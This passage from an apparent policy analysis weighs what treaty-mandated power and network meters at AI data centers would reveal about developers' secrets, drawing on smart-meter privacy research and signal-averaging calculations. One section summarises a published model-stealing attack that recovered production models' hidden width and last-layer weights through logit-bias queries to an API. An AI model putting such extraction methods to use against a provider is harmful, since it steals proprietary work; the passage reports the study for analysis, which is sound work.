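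Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that a lead in efficiency matters less at the frontier than a lead in compute. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. The best models at the end of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much of it as the best at the start. But if a treaty stopped such growth in compute, efficiency would become one of the main ways left to get ahead, and developers would have more reason to protect it.

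### What a meter adds to public estimates

Outsiders already calculate ratios like these without a meter. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, the model R1 was built to rival. When a developer publishes its model's size and number of training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, anyone can calculate the training compute more accurately than a site meter could measure it, so the meter would reveal nothing more about efficiency.

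Public figures for closed models are much less reliable. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while a reader commenting on MIRI's analysis put it at about 2 × 10^26. These estimates differ twentyfold, so any efficiency ratio for GPT-4.5 is close to guesswork. A calibrated meter at the right site and a good estimate of the share of the site's compute that went into the model could settle most of that disagreement. Metering could therefore reveal much more about a closed developer than is now public, even though the resulting ratio would still be imprecise.

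Outsiders have no benchmark scores for unreleased models, so a meter alone would show how much compute a developer used but not what the model could do. A treaty might also require the host to test powerful models before deployment. If the verifier received the scores, it could estimate the developer's algorithmic efficiency before the public knew the model existed. The verifier would lack most of the information it needs for this estimate if the host reported only whether the model passed.

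## Which development details are secrets worth protecting

A meter does a host little harm if it reveals something that its rival doesn't need or already knows. The harm from exposing a detail is roughly

harm = value to the rival × chance that it would not find out anyway × chance that the readings reveal it

If any of these factors is close to zero, so is the harm. For example, model weights are extremely valuable and hard to get, but a 10 Hz power meter cannot reveal them.

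A rival could use a development detail to copy the host's methods, or to forecast what the host will be able to do and when. Most quantities that meters can measure are more useful for forecasting than for copying. For example, knowing the date a training run ended could greatly help a rival's forecasts, but wouldn't help it copy the host's methods.

### What developers withhold

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 the same year. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that developers often justify this secrecy on grounds of competition and safety, since a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

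Developers still keep most of this to themselves. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) reports that they almost always hide even the total parameter count of their closed models. Nikolić suggests they do so for commercial reasons, because outsiders who knew a model's size could work out roughly what it costs to run. Epoch AI lists a training compute figure for most 2025 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but for only a few closed models from that year. It marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

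A company that releases a model's weights can't hide the architecture, because the files contain every matrix at its full size. Some developers even put the parameter counts in the name, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, so it seems willing to show how it builds an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, although it may have left its newest ideas out of them. A developer can still keep the batch size, the data mixture and the details of reinforcement learning private, because the weights don't show them.

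### What the lag of open models suggests

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index. If one point corresponds to about 25 percent more training compute, 8 points correspond to about six times as much.

Developers of open models are only about four months behind the leading companies, even though they are not supposed to have those companies' secrets. This is evidence that the secrets have limited value. Everything the leaders hide may save a developer this skilled only about four months in total. Part of the lag comes from having fewer chips, which stolen secrets would not fix. The architecture alone must save much less than four months, since anyone can already copy several good designs from open models.

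The four-month lag may be an underestimate. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which a rival state might care about more than the average. Some secrets have probably already leaked to open developers, through employees who changed jobs or through training on closed models' output, and the lag might be longer without those leaks.

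A treaty could also make secrets last longer. If it slowed progress at the frontier to a quarter of its current pace, an 8-point lead would equal four times as many months.

### What anyone can learn by using a model

Some architectural details have leaked through the ordinary customer interface. Carlini and colleagues found the hidden width of five OpenAI models this way, with the company's permission.

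Their method relies on the model's last layer. This layer takes a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden width, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because all the scores are calculated from only *h* numbers, the lists of scores can contain at most *h* independent patterns, however many prompts someone sends. The researchers sent random prompts and counted the patterns. For an open model with a width of 2,048, new prompts stopped adding patterns after about 2,048.

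OpenAI's interface showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had reconstructed the full list. Finding a model's width cost between $1 and $800. For less than $20, they also recovered the last layer's weights for two of the older models, up to a mathematical transformation that they could not determine.

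OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It let the researchers publish the widths of three models it had retired, but asked them to withhold those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

This response shows that the companies wanted to keep such details private. It is weaker evidence that the width alone was valuable, because the attack could also steal weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. OpenAI was also willing to reveal the widths of retired models, which suggests that this kind of secret loses its value when a newer model replaces the old one.

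Knowing a model's width would help a rival estimate the model's size, but only roughly unless the rival also knew the number of layers. It would help even less for a mixture-of-experts model.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size without special access. Nikolić asked models to continue passages from widely copied texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which larger models remember better. He calibrated the method on 19 open models that use all their weights for every token. It then gave a correct lower limit on size for each of the 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested. He then applied it to 21 closed models.

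*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. The idea is that a model can't deduce such facts and has to store them, and that a parameter can store only about 2 to 4 bits. Li fitted the relationship between correct answers and size on 93 open models. The estimates are accurate to within a factor of about 3, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could have anywhere from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Models that refuse to answer many questions look smaller than they are.

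An exact count from network traffic would therefore give a rival better information than it can get as a customer. It could also help the rival interpret the host's success. As Nikolić points out, someone who doesn't know a model's size can't tell whether it does well because of better algorithms, better data or more parameters. But the rival could not learn how to train such a model from the count alone.

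### What companies and prosecutors have taken to court

Court cases suggest which secrets people consider worth protecting. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of confidential information he had taken. It covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips.

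In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

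The files in this case were useful for copying. Mint quotes a document in which a company that Ding founded in China claimed experience with Google's platform and said it only needed to replicate and upgrade that platform. Even a very good power meter could not replace such files, because it might show that a cluster runs efficiently but not how the engineers achieved that.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports, she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former engineer to take secrets. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* adds that xAI cannot refile it. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it gives little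 indication of how valuable the information was. It does suggest that a company may struggle to prove that a competitor was behind the loss of its secrets.

Another xAI case concerns the size of training datasets, which meters might expose. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. xAI argued that both were trade secrets, as were its methods for cleaning data. A press report reposted by SoylentNews quotes xAI as arguing that competitors who knew even the size of its datasets could judge how much data it lacked.

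In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal in November but had not published a decision by the end of that month, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

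A verifier that combined power and traffic readings might estimate the number of training tokens, which can exceed the size of the dataset because developers can train on the same data more than once. If xAI is right, this estimate would be worth protecting. But its competitors' willingness to publish summaries suggests that an approximate size is not very sensitive, and that the exact sources, which a meter wouldn't reveal, matter more.

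### What the European Union already requires

European law requires developers to document many of the same details. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must record, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the design of the training process, the origin of the data, the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities if they ask for it.

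The Act exempts many open-source models from this duty if their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture. Models that the EU considers a systemic risk are not exempt.

A host might therefore have to disclose more to a regulator in Brussels than a rival could learn from a power meter. But giving the same figures to a rival state is riskier. The AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential and does not train models that compete with the host's, whereas a rival state could pass what it learned to its own companies or armed forces. The developer could also go to court if European officials leaked a secret, but a host could do little except protest or leave the treaty if its rival misused meter readings.

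The developer also knows what is in the documentation, which contains the figures that the law asks for, whereas a meter trace contains details that neither side may have noticed. The rival could store the readings and analyze them again years later with better methods, so a host can't be sure how much it has disclosed. Meter readings also arrive while a model is still in training, but the EU's duty concerns models that companies offer on the European market.

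These differences depend partly on who holds the readings. An international agency with strict confidentiality rules would be more like the AI Office than a rival's intelligence service, as long as its staff did not pass the data to their own governments.

### Ranking the details

Weights are the most valuable secret because they give a rival the finished model without the cost of training it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, calls them the provider's most valuable assets, along with the smaller sets of weights that adapt a model for individual customers. A developer at the level of the best open models would catch up with the best closed models at once if it obtained their weights.

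Scher and Thiergart also treat weights as central, citing RAND research on how to secure them. They suggest that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through strict chip export controls and very strong security for weights. Domestic regulation could then be enough to control the most advanced models. This would work only if rivals could not catch up quickly by other means, which the four-month lag of open models makes doubtful.

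Data mixtures and reinforcement-learning methods are probably the next most important secrets to protect, since a rival could apply them directly to its own models. Power meters and byte counters reveal almost nothing about either. At most, they might show that a developer uses reinforcement learning, which many developers already do. A tap that recorded the contents of network traffic would be far more dangerous, because it could capture training examples and code.

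The timing of training runs may be the most sensitive detail that a slow power meter exposes. Even daily readings could warn a rival that a new model was coming, and outsiders have few other reliable ways to learn this before the developer announces something. But the information loses most of its value once the model is released, so a host could protect it by delaying the readings instead of making them less detailed, if the treaty allowed the delay.

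Total compute is more useful to a rival that also has test scores, because the two together indicate the host's algorithmic efficiency. Active parameters, batch size and training tokens would mainly help a rival understand how the host scaled up its model, which could spare the rival some experiments. Hardware failure rates matter less, because Meta published its own for Llama 3 and a rival could learn how reliable similar hardware is by running it.

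Serving volume is commercially sensitive because competitors can use it to estimate revenue. A rival state could also use it to estimate how many chips the host could move from serving customers to training in an emergency.

Military use is hard to compare with the other secrets because its value isn't measured in months of progress. A power trace can't show what a computation is for, but if a rival already knew that a site served the armed forces, an unusual rise in its power use might warn of an operation. This is conjecture, and the signal would be much harder to interpret at a site that also served the public. AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both exempt systems used only for national security or defense. A host would probably want the same exemption from metering, but the verifier could hardly accept it for sites large enough to be used to break the treaty.

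### Ideas and measurements

People who think progress depends mainly on algorithmic ideas will consider most meter readings fairly harmless, and Epoch AI's figures offer some support for this view. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though that estimate is speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods could explain this, although training on other models' output may explain part of it.

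Mertens and colleagues give more weight to compute, but this doesn't make the measured quantities much more useful for copying. A rival that learned how much compute the host had used would still need to obtain the chips. If ideas matter most, the meters don't help a rival either, because they don't reveal those ideas.

Baker and colleagues have similar priorities. They define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorized access. Their examples don't include run timing or compute totals.

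This may underestimate the risk from combining details. Parameters, tokens, batch size and compute together describe how a successful developer scaled its model. A rival with plenty of chips could find a good combination through its own experiments, but one with few chips might save a lot of compute by starting from the host's choices. The meters' value for forecasting also doesn't depend on whether ideas or compute matter more.

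The table ranks the details by judgment, since nobody has measured how many months most of them are worth. Estimates of what network instruments would expose come mostly from calculation, not experiment. "Counters" record the size and timing of transfers, while "content taps" record the data itself.

| Detail | Value to a rival | Other sources | Board meter | Rack or facility meter | Network instruments |
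|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high | None for closed models, short of theft | Recovered only in part and on small devices | Not exposed | Content taps between accelerators could copy them |
| Data mixture | High | General summaries; former employees | Not exposed | Not exposed | Content taps only |
| Reinforcement-learning methods | High | Papers; former employees | Possible hints | Possible hints from slow changes in power | Hints from counters; code from content taps |
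| Military use | Potentially very high, but not for building models | Intelligence work | Purpose not exposed | Unusual activity at a known military site | Destinations of traffic at the site boundary |
| Run timing and release dates | Medium to high until release | Few before an announcement | Exposed | Exposed, even by daily readings | Exposed by counters |
| Total compute | Medium; higher with test scores | Rough estimates | Exposed if the meter measures steady current | Exposed, even by monthly readings | Can be calculated from parameters and tokens |
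| Serving volume | Medium, mainly commercial | Revenue figures | Exposed in part | Rough estimate | Good estimate at the site boundary |
| Batch size and training tokens | Low to medium | Some technical reports | Exposed only in combination with model size | Changes in batch size exposed; otherwise only in combination with model size | Can be calculated with power readings |
| Active parameters | Low to medium | Open-weight releases | Partial estimate | Exposed only in combination with batch size | Can be calculated with power readings |
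| Total parameters | Low to medium | Within a factor of about 3 from questioning the model | Partial estimate | Not exposed | Can be calculated from gradient traffic |
| Layer structure and dimensions | Low for a familiar design; high for a new type of layer | Open-weight releases; customer interfaces in the past | Exposed in tests on small, familiar models | Probably not exposed at 10 Hz | Width and depth can be calculated in some setups |
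| Failure rates | Low | Meta's figures for Llama 3; experience with similar hardware | Exposed | Exposed by readings every few minutes | Exposed by counters |

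## What smart-meter privacy research found

No treaty has yet put a meter in a data center, but many homes already have *smart meters*, which record electricity use at short intervals and send the readings to the utility. A smart meter that reports every 15 minutes sends 2,880 readings in 30 days, compared with one monthly total from a traditional meter. Researchers have tested what these readings reveal about the people in the house, and how much of that information can be hidden by longer intervals or other defences.

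### Picking appliances out of the total

The basic technique, *non-intrusive load monitoring*, is older than the smart meter. The engineer George Hart developed it in the 1980s to identify which appliances are running in a home from its total power use. As Hart explains in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, it relies on appliances switching on and off independently. If a refrigerator draws 250 watts, the total rises by that much when its motor starts and falls by the same amount when it stops.

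The monitor records every such step and groups steps of similar size. It also measures reactive power, which flows back and forth between an appliance and the grid without doing any work. Motors have a lot of it and heaters almost none, so measuring it helps separate appliances that draw similar amounts of ordinary power. Timing also helps, because an electric stove burner switches on and off every few seconds to hold its temperature, while an oven does so over minutes.

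Hart's *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989) reports tests of a prototype monitor in three homes. The monitor detected 75 to 90 percent of the times when the appliances it had identified switched on or off. In one home Hart could tell that somebody regularly showered at noon, which the residents confirmed. In another he could tell when the heated water bed was made, because its heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered it.

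The method has trouble with appliances whose power varies smoothly, such as dimmed lights, because they produce no clear steps. It also misses anything that never switches off.

Hart built the monitor to help utilities study demand, but he worried about other uses. It could sit on a utility pole, where residents wouldn't notice it. He wrote that he would be surprised if governments were not already monitoring foreign embassies this way, though he had no evidence that they were.

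### Daily routines and television programs

Hart's monitor produces a list of appliances. In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010) tried to learn how residents lived, without using a library of appliance signatures. They recorded each home's total power every second for two months in three homes. They then used a standard clustering program to group similar stretches of the trace, without any information about what caused them.

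The researchers then removed the appliances that run by themselves, which left mostly human activity. They identified these appliances by looking at periods when little else was happening, such as a trip away from home, when one trace still showed a dehumidifier running for two hours in every four. Residents kept a diary of lights and appliances for at least three days, which the researchers used to label the groups. They could then see when people were home, when they slept and whether they used the stove for breakfast. One trace also showed the time of a car break-in, because the thief had set off a motion-activated light.

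Molina-Markham and colleagues support these inferences with examples and diaries rather than error rates, so it is hard to say how often the inferences would be wrong in a fourth home. They did show that the level of detail depends on how often the meter is read. The stove, toaster and coffee maker appeared separately in a breakfast trace with one reading a second, but one reading every 30 seconds revealed little about any of them.

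Meter readings taken every two seconds can reveal what is on television. *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues, 2012) reports measurements from a commercial meter in a private house in Germany. The television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes, so it drew about 70 watts less for a black picture than for a white one.

The researchers predicted each film's power trace from the film file, so they did not have to record it in advance. They calculated the brightness of every frame, converted it to a power level and averaged the results over two seconds to match the meter. They then slid each five-minute chunk of predictions along the household's measured trace and looked for places where the two rose and fell together. For the opening minutes of two films and a television episode, the correlation between predicted and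 measured power was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

In meter readings, a film that goes from a long dark scene to a long bright one looks much like somebody switching on a lamp. The software therefore discarded chunks in which most values lay close to two levels, which removed many false matches but also some correct ones. According to the paper's text, the researchers' preferred settings identified 11 of 12 test chunks with one false match, but the results table lists 8 identified and no false matches. The loosest setting identified all 12 but produced 69 false matches.

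The attack's success also depended on the television and the program. One television whose power changed by only 3 watts still gave matches for three films and a television show when nothing else was on the meter, but another gave none. Cinema films were almost always identifiable, but news and talk shows often were not, because their brightness hardly changes. When the software searched ordinary household traces for 653 film files, it produced 35.5 false matches a day. Requiring matches to two chunks of the same film, the right time apart, eliminated these in the tests, but a library of every film ever made would produce many more false matches.

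Live television was much easier to identify because, as Greveler and colleagues point out, a snoop has only a few dozen stations to compare and already knows when each scene was broadcast. A later study, *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020), reports 93.6 percent accuracy against 20 reference channels.

### What longer intervals remove

Most utilities read meters far less often than every two seconds. In *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, Eibl and Engel (2015) found that an appliance becomes harder to detect once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance stays on.

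A short calculation suggests why. If each reading is an average, it shows an appliance's full power only when the appliance runs for the whole interval. An appliance that runs for at least the length of two intervals always fills at least one, whenever it starts. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes will therefore show its full power in at least one 90-second reading. It adds at most 400 watts to a 15-minute reading, an increase that many other appliances could explain.

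Averaging a home's meter readings over longer intervals hides its kettle use more easily than its residents' habits. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, used a year of 15-minute readings from 1,208 Austrian homes. They trained classifiers to use one week of readings to infer eight facts about a household, including whether it had more than two residents, lived in an apartment or owned a swimming pool. They then summed the readings over longer and longer intervals, up to one total for the whole week.

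On the study's scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. With readings every 15 minutes, the best classifier scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on whether a home was an apartment, was larger than 100 square meters or used a heat pump. Hourly readings were almost as revealing. For households with more than two residents, the score fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. Most of the loss came as the interval between readings grew from two hours to a day, and beyond that the scores hardly changed. With one reading a week, the classifier still scored roughly 0.36 on the three easiest facts.

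Inferences about a home's lasting features held up best. A home's lowest reading was usually the best clue to its size, because larger homes use more electricity even when nobody is doing anything. The pattern of use within a day was a better clue to whether a home had a swimming pool. With 15-minute readings, the classifier was right about pools 81 percent of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right about 73 percent of the time, since that share of homes had no pool.

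The scores may also overstate how well the classifier would work on homes it has never seen. Radovanovic and colleagues describe setting aside 10 percent of the weekly records for testing, rather than 10 percent of the homes. If they chose those weeks at random, nearly every home in the test also appeared in the training data, and the classifier could have learned to recognize individual homes. Earlier work with 30-minute readings scored only 0.34 on household size and 0.18 on the size of the home, although it used a different dataset and weaker classifiers.

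None of these scores measure *occupancy*, or whether anyone is home at a given time. Molina-Markham and colleagues judged that readings somewhere between a minute and an hour apart could show whether a person had stayed home during the day, but they did not test this at the longer intervals. Their judgment is plausible because an absence lasts for hours. If Eibl and Engel's rule applies to absences as it does to appliances, an eight-hour absence should start to become harder to detect only when readings are more than four hours apart. The time of day would matter, though, because a home also uses less power when people are asleep.

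### Defences and what they cost

Longer intervals also make the readings less useful to the utility, so researchers have looked for ways to keep frequent readings without exposing each home. The University of Klagenfurt's *Privacy vs. NILM* describes three approaches: separating the readings from the customer's name, combining neighbors' readings, and using a battery or controllable appliance to change what the meter registers.

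Kursawe and others proposed in 2011 that each meter add a secret number, or mask, to its reading, so that readings can be combined without trusting anyone to see them all. The masks in a group add up to zero. If three homes use 400, 900 and 1,700 watts and their masks are 5,200, −3,100 and −2,100, the utility receives 5,600, −2,200 and −400. It can't work out any one home's use from these numbers, but they add up to the correct 3,000 watts. Encryption that lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them can do the same job. Neither method wastes electricity or makes the total less accurate, but if one meter fails, its mask is missing and the total is wrong until the other meters correct for it.

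The utility still has to bill each customer. Molina-Markham and colleagues proposed that the meter calculate the bill itself and prove that it is correct with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The bill is a simple sum:

bill = sum over all intervals of (price in the interval × energy used in the interval)

The researchers assumed a utility that follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn whatever it can from the data. This also fairly describes a verifier that reads only the agreed instruments.

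An exact group total can still give a household away. If everyone else on the street is on vacation, the total is mostly the remaining home. Ács and Castelluccia's scheme, which Greveler and colleagues mention as an extension of masking, therefore adds random noise to achieve *differential privacy*. This property limits how much any one home can affect what the utility sees. For any total the utility might receive,

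probability with the home's real reading ≤ e^ε × probability with any other reading

where a smaller ε means more privacy. The standard way to achieve this is to add noise whose size is the largest possible change in one home's reading divided by ε. If a home can draw up to 10 kilowatts and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 kilowatts. That is 1.4 percent of the total for 1,000 homes that use 1 kilowatt each, but 140 percent for ten such homes. The cost in accuracy depends almost entirely on the size of the crowd. It also rises with the number of readings, since the values of ε for successive readings add up in the worst case.

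A battery protects a single home's privacy without the need to combine its readings with those of other homes. Hart suggested charging and discharging a battery at random to create false steps in the metered load. Kalogridis and colleagues (2010) and McLaughlin and colleagues (2011) instead proposed using the battery to keep the metered load as flat as possible.

The size of the battery determines what it can hide. Running a kettle for three minutes takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which a small battery can supply, but evening out a whole day's use takes far more. The Austrian homes used 14.6 kilowatt-hours a day on average. If such a home used 60 percent of that in six evening hours, the battery would have to supply about 5 kilowatt-hours each evening and recharge at other times. At a loss of 10 percent, this would waste around 190 kilowatt-hours a year, or 3.5 percent of the home's electricity,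 and the household would also have to buy the battery. Because a battery only moves energy use from one hour to another, the weekly total would still reveal roughly as much as before.

All of these defences give up some accuracy, money or convenience for privacy. In 2013, Sankar and colleagues expressed the choice as a problem in information theory. Let X be a home's real load, X̂ the version the utility receives, and Y the private activity that affects the load. The best possible defence then achieves

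minimum of I(Y; X̂), subject to average of (X − X̂)² ≤ D

Here I(Y; X̂) is the number of bits the released readings reveal about the private activity, and D is the largest average squared error the utility will accept.

The simplest case shows how the two sides trade off. Suppose the load itself is the secret, successive readings are independent, and they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smallest possible leakage is then

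bits revealed per reading = ½ × log₂(σ² ÷ D)

If σ is 1,000 watts and the utility accepts a typical error of 250 watts, each reading reveals at least 2 bits. The minimum falls to 1 bit at an error of 500 watts and to zero at 1,000 watts, where using the average would be just as accurate. When a load contains patterns that vary at different speeds, the best release drops those weaker than a single cutoff and keeps a blurred version of the rest. In a home, that would tend to remove small, occasional events and leave the heating.

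### Compulsory meters in law

The Dutch Senate blocked two smart-meter bills in 2009, according to *Smart Metering and Privacy in Europe*. Senators feared that hackers could intercept the readings and doubted that compulsory meters were compatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Van Staden ten Brink (2009) reported that the minister responded by letting consumers choose whether to have a smart meter.

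A speech in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, raised objections beyond privacy. It cited a Tilburg University report on the conflict with Article 8, as well as cost-benefit studies and the minister's admission that the promised 2 percent energy saving was not certain. The Senate passed a revised law in February 2011. Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* explains that under this law refusing a smart meter was no longer an offence, and grid companies could read the meters only for certain purposes, such as billing.

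Residents of Naperville, Illinois, had no such choice. The city's utility installed meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. A citizens' group sued, and in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. The case had not reached trial, so the court accepted as true the group's claim that 15-minute readings show when people are home, sleeping or eating. The ruling is therefore not independent evidence for that claim.

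The Seventh Circuit nevertheless found the search reasonable. The readings helped the utility restore power after outages and charge less when demand was low. The utility's own employees reviewed the readings, and police would need a warrant or court order to get them. Using too much electricity was also not a crime. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave other officials easier access.

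A treaty meter would fail most of these tests. It might report ten times a second to a foreign government, and its purpose would be to catch violations. The court also relied on the special protection of the home, which a company's data center does not have. The Dutch bill is the more useful precedent. It failed partly because it did not limit what the readings were for, and legislators ratifying an AI treaty could raise the same objection on behalf of the metered companies.

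### One customer with no neighbors

A household's readings can blend in with its neighbors', but a large data center usually has its own connection. Removing the customer's name from the readings would not disguise a 100-megawatt site, because a rival could recognize it by its size. Masking individual readings would help only if the treaty limited a host's total across many sites, since a verifier that has to check each site needs each site's reading.

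Noise works no better if the host wants to hide the level of its power use. By the calculation above, hiding whether a site draws zero or 100 megawatts would take noise of about 140 megawatts. If the host only wanted to hide details that change the reading by up to 1 megawatt, noise of 1.4 megawatts would be enough for one reading, an error of 1.4 percent at full load. But if a detail repeats, the verifier could average 10,000 readings and reduce the noise to 14 kilowatts, so the noise protects the host only if the verifier takes few readings.

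The site contains many chips, but during a training run their power rises and falls together. Hart's method can only separate appliances that switch at different times, so it would detect the chips as one very large appliance. The host has little reason to hide individual chips, though. It wants to hide the behavior of the whole job, which is still visible in the site's total power.

A site with one dominant job is like a house where only Greveler and colleagues' television is on. They needed five minutes without much interference, and a training run can last for months. *Enhancing User Privacy by Preprocessing*, which studies meters on individual appliances, also notes that separating loads works much better when fewer appliances run at once. Sites with many tenants or a lot of inference are more like office buildings. *Non Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring in Commercial Buildings* found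 it difficult to divide whole-building readings taken every 15 to 60 minutes into their main components, especially when several, such as fans and a chiller, varied at the same time.

The television attack recognized films that the researchers already had on file. Similarly, a verifier could most easily recognize a model or training setup it already knew, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did with published models on one chip. But it might not need recorded traces. Greveler and colleagues predicted each trace from the film itself, and a verifier could try to predict a site's trace from candidate model sizes and batch sizes. Many candidates would produce the same iteration time, so this search would leave a list of possibilities, whereas the film search found a single title.

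Learned classifiers would have far less labeled data to learn from. Radovanovic and colleagues had data from more than a thousand homes whose owners had filled in a questionnaire, while only a few sites in the world train the largest models, and their operators don't publish the labels a classifier would need. A verifier could record training runs on its own side's clusters, but the classifier might then learn patterns that the host's clusters don't share. The possible flaw in the Austrian test would not be a problem here, though. A treaty meter would record the same site for years, so a rival would want a classifier that recognizes that site's patterns and can therefore spot a change.

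Eibl and Engel's rule should hold for any single event that changes a site's power use, but their 15-minute result should not carry over to data centers, because it reflects how long people run kettles and ovens. The Austrian finding about weekly totals applies more easily, because a data center's size and overall activity persist, like the size of a home, and neither long measurement intervals nor batteries hide them.

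Batteries would also raise suspicion. Hart noted that false steps in the load can be detected, and that the first people to install a device that creates them would probably be those with something to hide, such as a counterfeiter with a printing press. A rival could be just as suspicious of a host that flattened its load, although data centers have ordinary engineering reasons to do so.

The largest difference is what the readings are for. A utility can accept a small error in every reading because the errors barely affect its plans. A verifier cares about rare violations, and an average squared error says little about whether it would catch one. For a treaty, the problem that Sankar and colleagues posed would have to become something like

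minimum of I(S; T̂ | C), subject to chance of a missed violation ≤ α and chance of a false alarm ≤ β

where S is again the secret and C the compliance answer, T̂ is the released trace, and α and β are error rates that both sides accept.

The best defence depends on the condition. Under the original condition, a release would keep the strongest patterns, including the training cadence at a synchronized site. If the treaty limits only total energy, the host can remove the cadence completely without affecting the check, and a proof like the one for household bills could in principle replace the trace. If the verifier has to find out whether the site is training at all, the cadence may be its main evidence. The host could then hide the exact number of iterations per second, but not the presence of a regular beat.

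## How much detail averaging and slower sampling remove

A treaty could make a meter's trace less detailed by averaging each reading over a longer time or by taking fewer readings, but only averaging reliably protects the host.

### What averaging does to a pattern

Suppose a site's power rises and falls smoothly f times a second, and each reading is the average over a window of w seconds. Then

swing in the readings = real swing × |sin(πfw) ÷ (πfw)|

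with the angle in radians. Kimpson and colleagues use this formula in their model of a facility meter. For a training cadence of 1 Hz, a half-second window leaves 0.64 of the swing. A one-second window leaves nothing, because every reading covers exactly one cycle and the high and low parts cancel. A 15-minute window leaves at most 0.00035, which would turn a 10-megawatt swing into 3.5 kilowatts or less.

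Averaging cancels a power swing completely only when the window covers a whole number of cycles. A one-second window removes a 1 Hz cycle but leaves 11 percent of the swing at 0.9 Hz, 21 percent at 1.5 Hz and 64 percent at 0.5 Hz. It would leave 98 percent of the swing from the 10-second iterations that *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* allows for.

Since cadences differ between runs and drift within them, a host should plan for the worst case:

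largest fraction left = 1 ÷ (πfw)

The averaging window has to be at least 32 seconds long to guarantee that a one-second cycle shrinks to 1 percent of its size or less. For a 10-second cycle, it has to be more than five minutes long.

Averaging does not affect the energy total as long as the windows follow one another without gaps, because the energy in each window is its average power multiplied by its length. If a site draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds of every second and 60 megawatts for the other 0.3, a 15-minute reading would show an average of 88 megawatts, or 22 megawatt-hours, with no trace of the cycle.

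### Why slower sampling is not enough

A rule that allowed one reading a second, but did not require averaging, would let the meter record the power at one instant in each second. A fast pattern would still appear in those readings, disguised as a slower one. The same effect can make a car's wheels seem to turn slowly in a film. The pattern appears at

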